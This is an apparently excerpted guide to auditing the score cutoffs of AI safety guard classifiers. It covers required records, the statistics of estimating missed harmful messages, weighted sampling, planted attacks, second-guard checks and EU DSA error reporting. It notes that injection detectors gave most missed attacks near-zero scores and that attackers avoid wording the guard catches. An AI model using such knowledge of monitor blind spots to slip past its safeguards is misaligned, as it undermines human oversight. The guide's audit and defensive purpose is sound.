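8. Store the new cutoff with its date, the reference set used, and the measured FPR and detection rate, and tell everyone who relies on the scores that the version has changed.

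## Auditing a cutoff in use

An auditor has to find out which cutoff a guard is using, why the company chose it, and how often the guard is wrong. The first two should be in the company's records. To measure the error rate, people have to read messages, including many that the guard let through.

### Records to ask for

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Version of the guard and, for a probe, of the model it reads | Whether either changed after the company set the cutoff |
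| Prompt template | The exact wording |
| Score definition | Which tokens or harm categories it uses, and any temperature or rescaling |
| Cutoff, its start date and the effect of a flag | Whether some products, languages or customers have their own cutoffs |
| Data behind the cutoff | Source, date, number of benign and harmful items, and who labelled them |
| Target and measured error rates | Whether the company measured them on data it had not used to set the cutoff |
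| Approvals | Who approved each change, and for what reason |

Records can be out of date, so the auditor should test them against the logs. Running a few hundred logged messages through the recorded version and template should reproduce the logged scores. Every flagged message should score at or above the recorded cutoff, and every passed message below it. Exceptions suggest a manual override, another guard or an unrecorded change. These tests require the scores of passed messages, which some companies may not keep.

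The order of events matters too. If a company raised its cutoff a week after a burst of complaints and did not measure misses again, the auditor should ask why.

### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers usually read what a guard flags, and users can complain if it blocks them wrongly. Messages that pass get neither review nor complaints. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals. The true share of wrongful bans is probably between the two, since some wrongly banned users never appeal, and those who do appeal probably have a better case than the average banned user. The figures don't count accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

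Suppose that in a week a guard flags 6,000 messages, 900 of them correctly, and passes one million, of which 100 are harmful. Its detection rate is 90% and its FPR is about 0.5%. An auditor who reads 600 random flags can estimate the number of false alarms, and therefore the FPR, to within about 3%.

The misses are much harder to estimate. A random sample of 10,000 passed messages contains one harmful message on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. If a sample of n messages contains none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 3 in 10,000, so up to 300 harmful messages may have passed and the detection rate could be as low as 75%.

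If the sample contains one harmful message, the best estimate is 100 misses, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 560, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. Estimating the misses to within 50% would take a sample of 160,000 messages, by the 16/p rule used earlier for false positives. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take over 1,300 hours.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter when misses are this rare. If they mislabel one in 1,000 benign messages as harmful, they will report about ten false misses for each real one in the sample. A second person should check every apparent miss. Mixing flagged and passed messages in one queue, without showing which is which, keeps the guard's decisions from influencing the reviewers.

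### Reading more messages near the cutoff

Misses are often more common just below the cutoff, so an auditor can read a larger share of the messages there and correct for this with weights. The auditor divides the passed messages into groups by score. If a group has N messages, and the auditor reads n of them at random and finds k harmful, then

estimated misses = sum over groups of k × N / n

Suppose 10,000 of the million passed messages score just below the cutoff and the other 990,000 score lower. The auditor reads 5,000 from each group, so each harmful message found in the upper group counts as 2 and each one found in the lower group counts as 198. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the estimated number of misses when the true number is 100.

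| Misses just below the cutoff | Misses further down | Error, random sample of 10,000 | Error, weighted sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 64 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 137 |

In the last row, weighted sampling does worse than random sampling because half of the items read come from a group with almost no misses. This can easily happen, since the injection detectors that Biswas tested gave most missed attacks scores close to zero.

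The audit would also tend to overstate the detection rate. In 62% of such samples, the auditor would find no misses in the lower group and perhaps two or three in the upper one. The auditor would then estimate about five misses and a detection rate above 99%, when the true rate is 90%. The auditor should therefore also report that finding no misses in 5,000 messages is consistent with up to about 600 misses in the lower group.

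The groups can also come from the scores of a classifier other than the audited guard. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated a moderation system with a keyword filter, then used a separate classifier's scores to group the comments that the filter let through. The best version of this method needed about half as many human labels as random sampling. For six Reddit forums, they calculated that it would need 15% to 42% fewer labels. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label the sampled comments.

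Wei and colleagues first labelled 50 comments from each group to decide which groups to read more of. That worked because 1.5% to 7% of the visible Reddit comments were personal attacks. If only one passed message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 50 will almost never include one, so an auditor would need another way to choose groups, such as looking at the guard's known weaknesses.

### Planted items and a second guard

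Harmful messages can be too rare in live traffic to measure detection well, so the company plants test items. It sends known harmful messages through the live system and counts how many the guard flags. With 300 items and a 90% detection rate, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Repeating the same set every week shows whether detection has changed. The items also go through the real prompt template, which an offline test might not reproduce.

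A test with planted attacks covers only attacks the testers thought of. Real attackers have a reason to avoid wording that the guard catches, so the detection rate on planted attacks is probably too high. It will be higher still if the guard's developers can see the planted attacks and train on them.

A second guard can search all the passed traffic, but its flags need checking because, with a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 10,000 benign messages from the million, along with at most 100 real misses. Its best use is probably to form the groups for weighted sampling.

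Auditors can also estimate a guard's detection rate by running a second guard and calculating what share of the harmful messages it catches were also caught by the first. Suppose 1,000 messages are harmful, the audited guard catches 900 and the second guard catches 800. If their errors are independent, the audited guard will have caught about 720 of those 800, which gives the correct detection rate of 90%. But if both guards tend to miss the same attacks, the overlap might be 780, which would give 97.5%. The estimate is likely to be too high in this way when the two guards were trained on similar data.

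Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company has begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is on its platforms. An auditor of such a system should ask how often people check the measuring model's labels, and whether that model shares training data with the one that removes content.

### Judging decisions without reading the messages

Some AI services promise customers that no employee will read their messages, so the company can't label a sample. *CorrectGuard* tests a way to assess a guard under this restriction. A second model reads each message and the guard's decision, then predicts whether the decision is correct. It is trained on labelled public data and needs no access to the guard's internals. For cases where even a model may not read the text, a stricter version uses a 3,072-bit "fingerprint" computed from the text with noise added.

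The researchers, who work at Microsoft, tested this on three open guards and 13 datasets. Each time, they held out one dataset and the second model learned from the other 12. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out datasets, using the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.4. The baseline is the guard's own accuracy, because someone who trusted every decision would be right that often.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging its decisions | Accuracy with fingerprints only |
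|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 helped a lot, while fingerprints made little difference. However, calling a guard's decision wrong means giving the opposite verdict, so GPT-5.4 is in effect a second, better guard. A company that could afford to run it on all its traffic might do better to let it make the decisions.

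Smaller models that return probabilities were useful for sorting decisions. The best of them could pick out 24% to 36% of decisions, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10%. The rest would need a further check.

The paper recommends the method for ranking decisions but not for estimating a guard's overall accuracy, because the second model's errors can far outnumber the guard's. In the example of one million passed messages, a second model that wrongly doubted just 1% of the correct decisions would report about 10,000 suspected misses when there were only 100 real ones. With Granite Guardian, the two best prompting methods gave no improvement on OpenOrca, the only entirely benign dataset and perhaps the one most like ordinary traffic. Different second models also shared some failures, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a decision was right.

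An auditor can still use the ranking to decide which messages to question. Someone with permission to read them, such as the customer's own staff, would then have to label a sample.

### When the flag rate changes

Suppose the guard in the earlier example starts flagging 12,000 messages a week instead of 6,000, while total traffic stays about the same. Users may be sending more harmful messages, or benign messages may be scoring higher than before.

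| | Before | More harmful messages | Benign messages score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 6,900 | 900 |
| False flags | 5,100 | 5,100 | 11,100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 58% | 7.5% |

Reading 200 random flags from each period is enough to distinguish these cases. If the share of correct flags has fallen, the next step is to rerun the benign reference set, as after a model update. If the guard flags more of the set than before, the guard or its settings have changed. If it flags the same share, users' harmless messages have probably changed. The reviewers' standards may also have shifted, so they should relabel some flags from the earlier period without seeing the old labels.

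A drop in flags could mean fewer attacks or lower scores for the same attacks. Planted items help distinguish the two, because their detection rate falls only if the guard has become worse at catching them.

Published counts rarely allow these checks. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful actions increased at least somewhat. Their number probably did increase, but their share of all such actions may have hardly changed, because the total also doubled. Meta had not published the precision of these actions, which would have shown whether that share changed.

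### Error rates by language and user group

The auditor should repeat the measurements for each language and each large group of users. At 1,600 benign messages per group, the number given earlier for a 1% FPR, covering the EU's 24 official languages would take 38,400 messages. A random sample of all traffic may include too few messages in less common languages. For example, a language with 1% of the traffic would supply about 100 of 10,000 messages.

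Comparing many groups also produces false warnings. If each test has a 5% chance of a false warning, testing 24 languages will produce about one on average. The auditor should test any flagged language again on new messages before recommending a separate cutoff for it.

The company may not know its users' languages or occupations. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) notes that Snapchat generally does not track the language of content and reports its error rates by country. Country is a rough substitute for language, particularly in multilingual countries such as Belgium. For occupation, an auditor could compare flag rates between business customers, such as a hospital and a chemical company. A high flag rate could reflect more harmful messages instead of more false alarms, so it is only a reason to read more of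 that customer's flagged messages.

### What EU law requires companies to report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or host users' content. Article 15 requires them to publish reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, providers have had to publish these reports at least once a year since February 2024. Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish them twice a year.

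Accuracy alone is a poor measure when most content is harmless. The keyword filter in the simulation by Wei and colleagues was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. They proposed that companies report precision and recall instead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system and to describe how they calculated these figures. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by language. Companies may describe other measures, such as the false-positive rate and miss rate, but are not required to.

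The reporting form has no field for the cutoff. A company could mention it in the free-text description of its automated tools, which has to cover their "parameters", but the instructions call only for a description in words. They also call for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense because recall depends on how much harmful content stayed up.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Their list of reported error measures contains no cutoffs. It does contain enough to work out what share of the test items broke the rules, if all three figures describe the same items:

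share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share violating (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | Over 100% |

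YouTube's accuracy is almost exactly what it would get by removing nothing. TikTok's figures imply that nearly every test item broke the rules, so the test may have covered mostly content TikTok had already picked out for review. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of items, perhaps because they are averages over countries. A reader can't use this table to rank the platforms. If one of them raised its cutoff next year, its precision might improve without any outsider knowing why.

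The language breakdown was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Figures for the same platform can also differ between reports. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide. Meta's EU reports for the second half of 2025 give the precision of automated moderation as 96% and 97%. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% for the second half in the new format. Different definitions seem a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in accuracy.

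The DSA also covers some AI chatbots, at least in part. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some features of Claude.ai. Both documents describe automated moderation in general terms, without error rates or cutoffs, and refer readers to separate data files. Anthropic adds that the official form doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

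Davy calls the accuracy information published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless". That description fits several rows of the table, but it is too harsh for precision and recall when a company also explains how it measured them. Independent audits could help. Zornetta (2026) considers the audit requirement in Article 37 one of the DSA's most significant innovations for dealing with platform disclosures that outsiders can't verify. Unlike readers of a public report, an auditor with access to a company's records can ask for the cutoff and a sample of passed messages.

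### A reporting template

The entries below describe an imaginary guard with the traffic from the earlier example. Ranges are 95% intervals. A company that publishes only part of this should at least include the cutoff, the FPR, and the number of passed messages that people read.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Guard and version | Prompt guard 4.2, in use since 12 October 2026 |
| Input format | Template 7: latest user message and previous answer |
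| Score | Probability of "unsafe" against "safe", no temperature |
| Cutoff | 0.62 since 20 October 2026; a flag blocks the message |
| Approved by | Head of trust and safety, 19 October 2026 |
| Data behind the cutoff | 20,000 benign messages from September traffic, each labelled by two people |
| Target FPR | 0.5% |
| Measured FPR | 0.51% (0.49% to 0.52%), from reading 600 of 6,000 flags |
| Passed messages read | 10,000 at random from 1,000,000; 1 was harmful |
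| Estimated misses | 100 (3 to 560) |
| Detection rate | 90% (62% to 99.7%) |
| Planted items | 276 of 300 flagged; weakest type was encoded text, 31 of 50 |
| Languages and user groups | Highest FPR in Hungarian, 22 of 1,600 benign messages (1.4%) |
| Changes since the last report | Cutoff lowered from 0.66; same guard and template |
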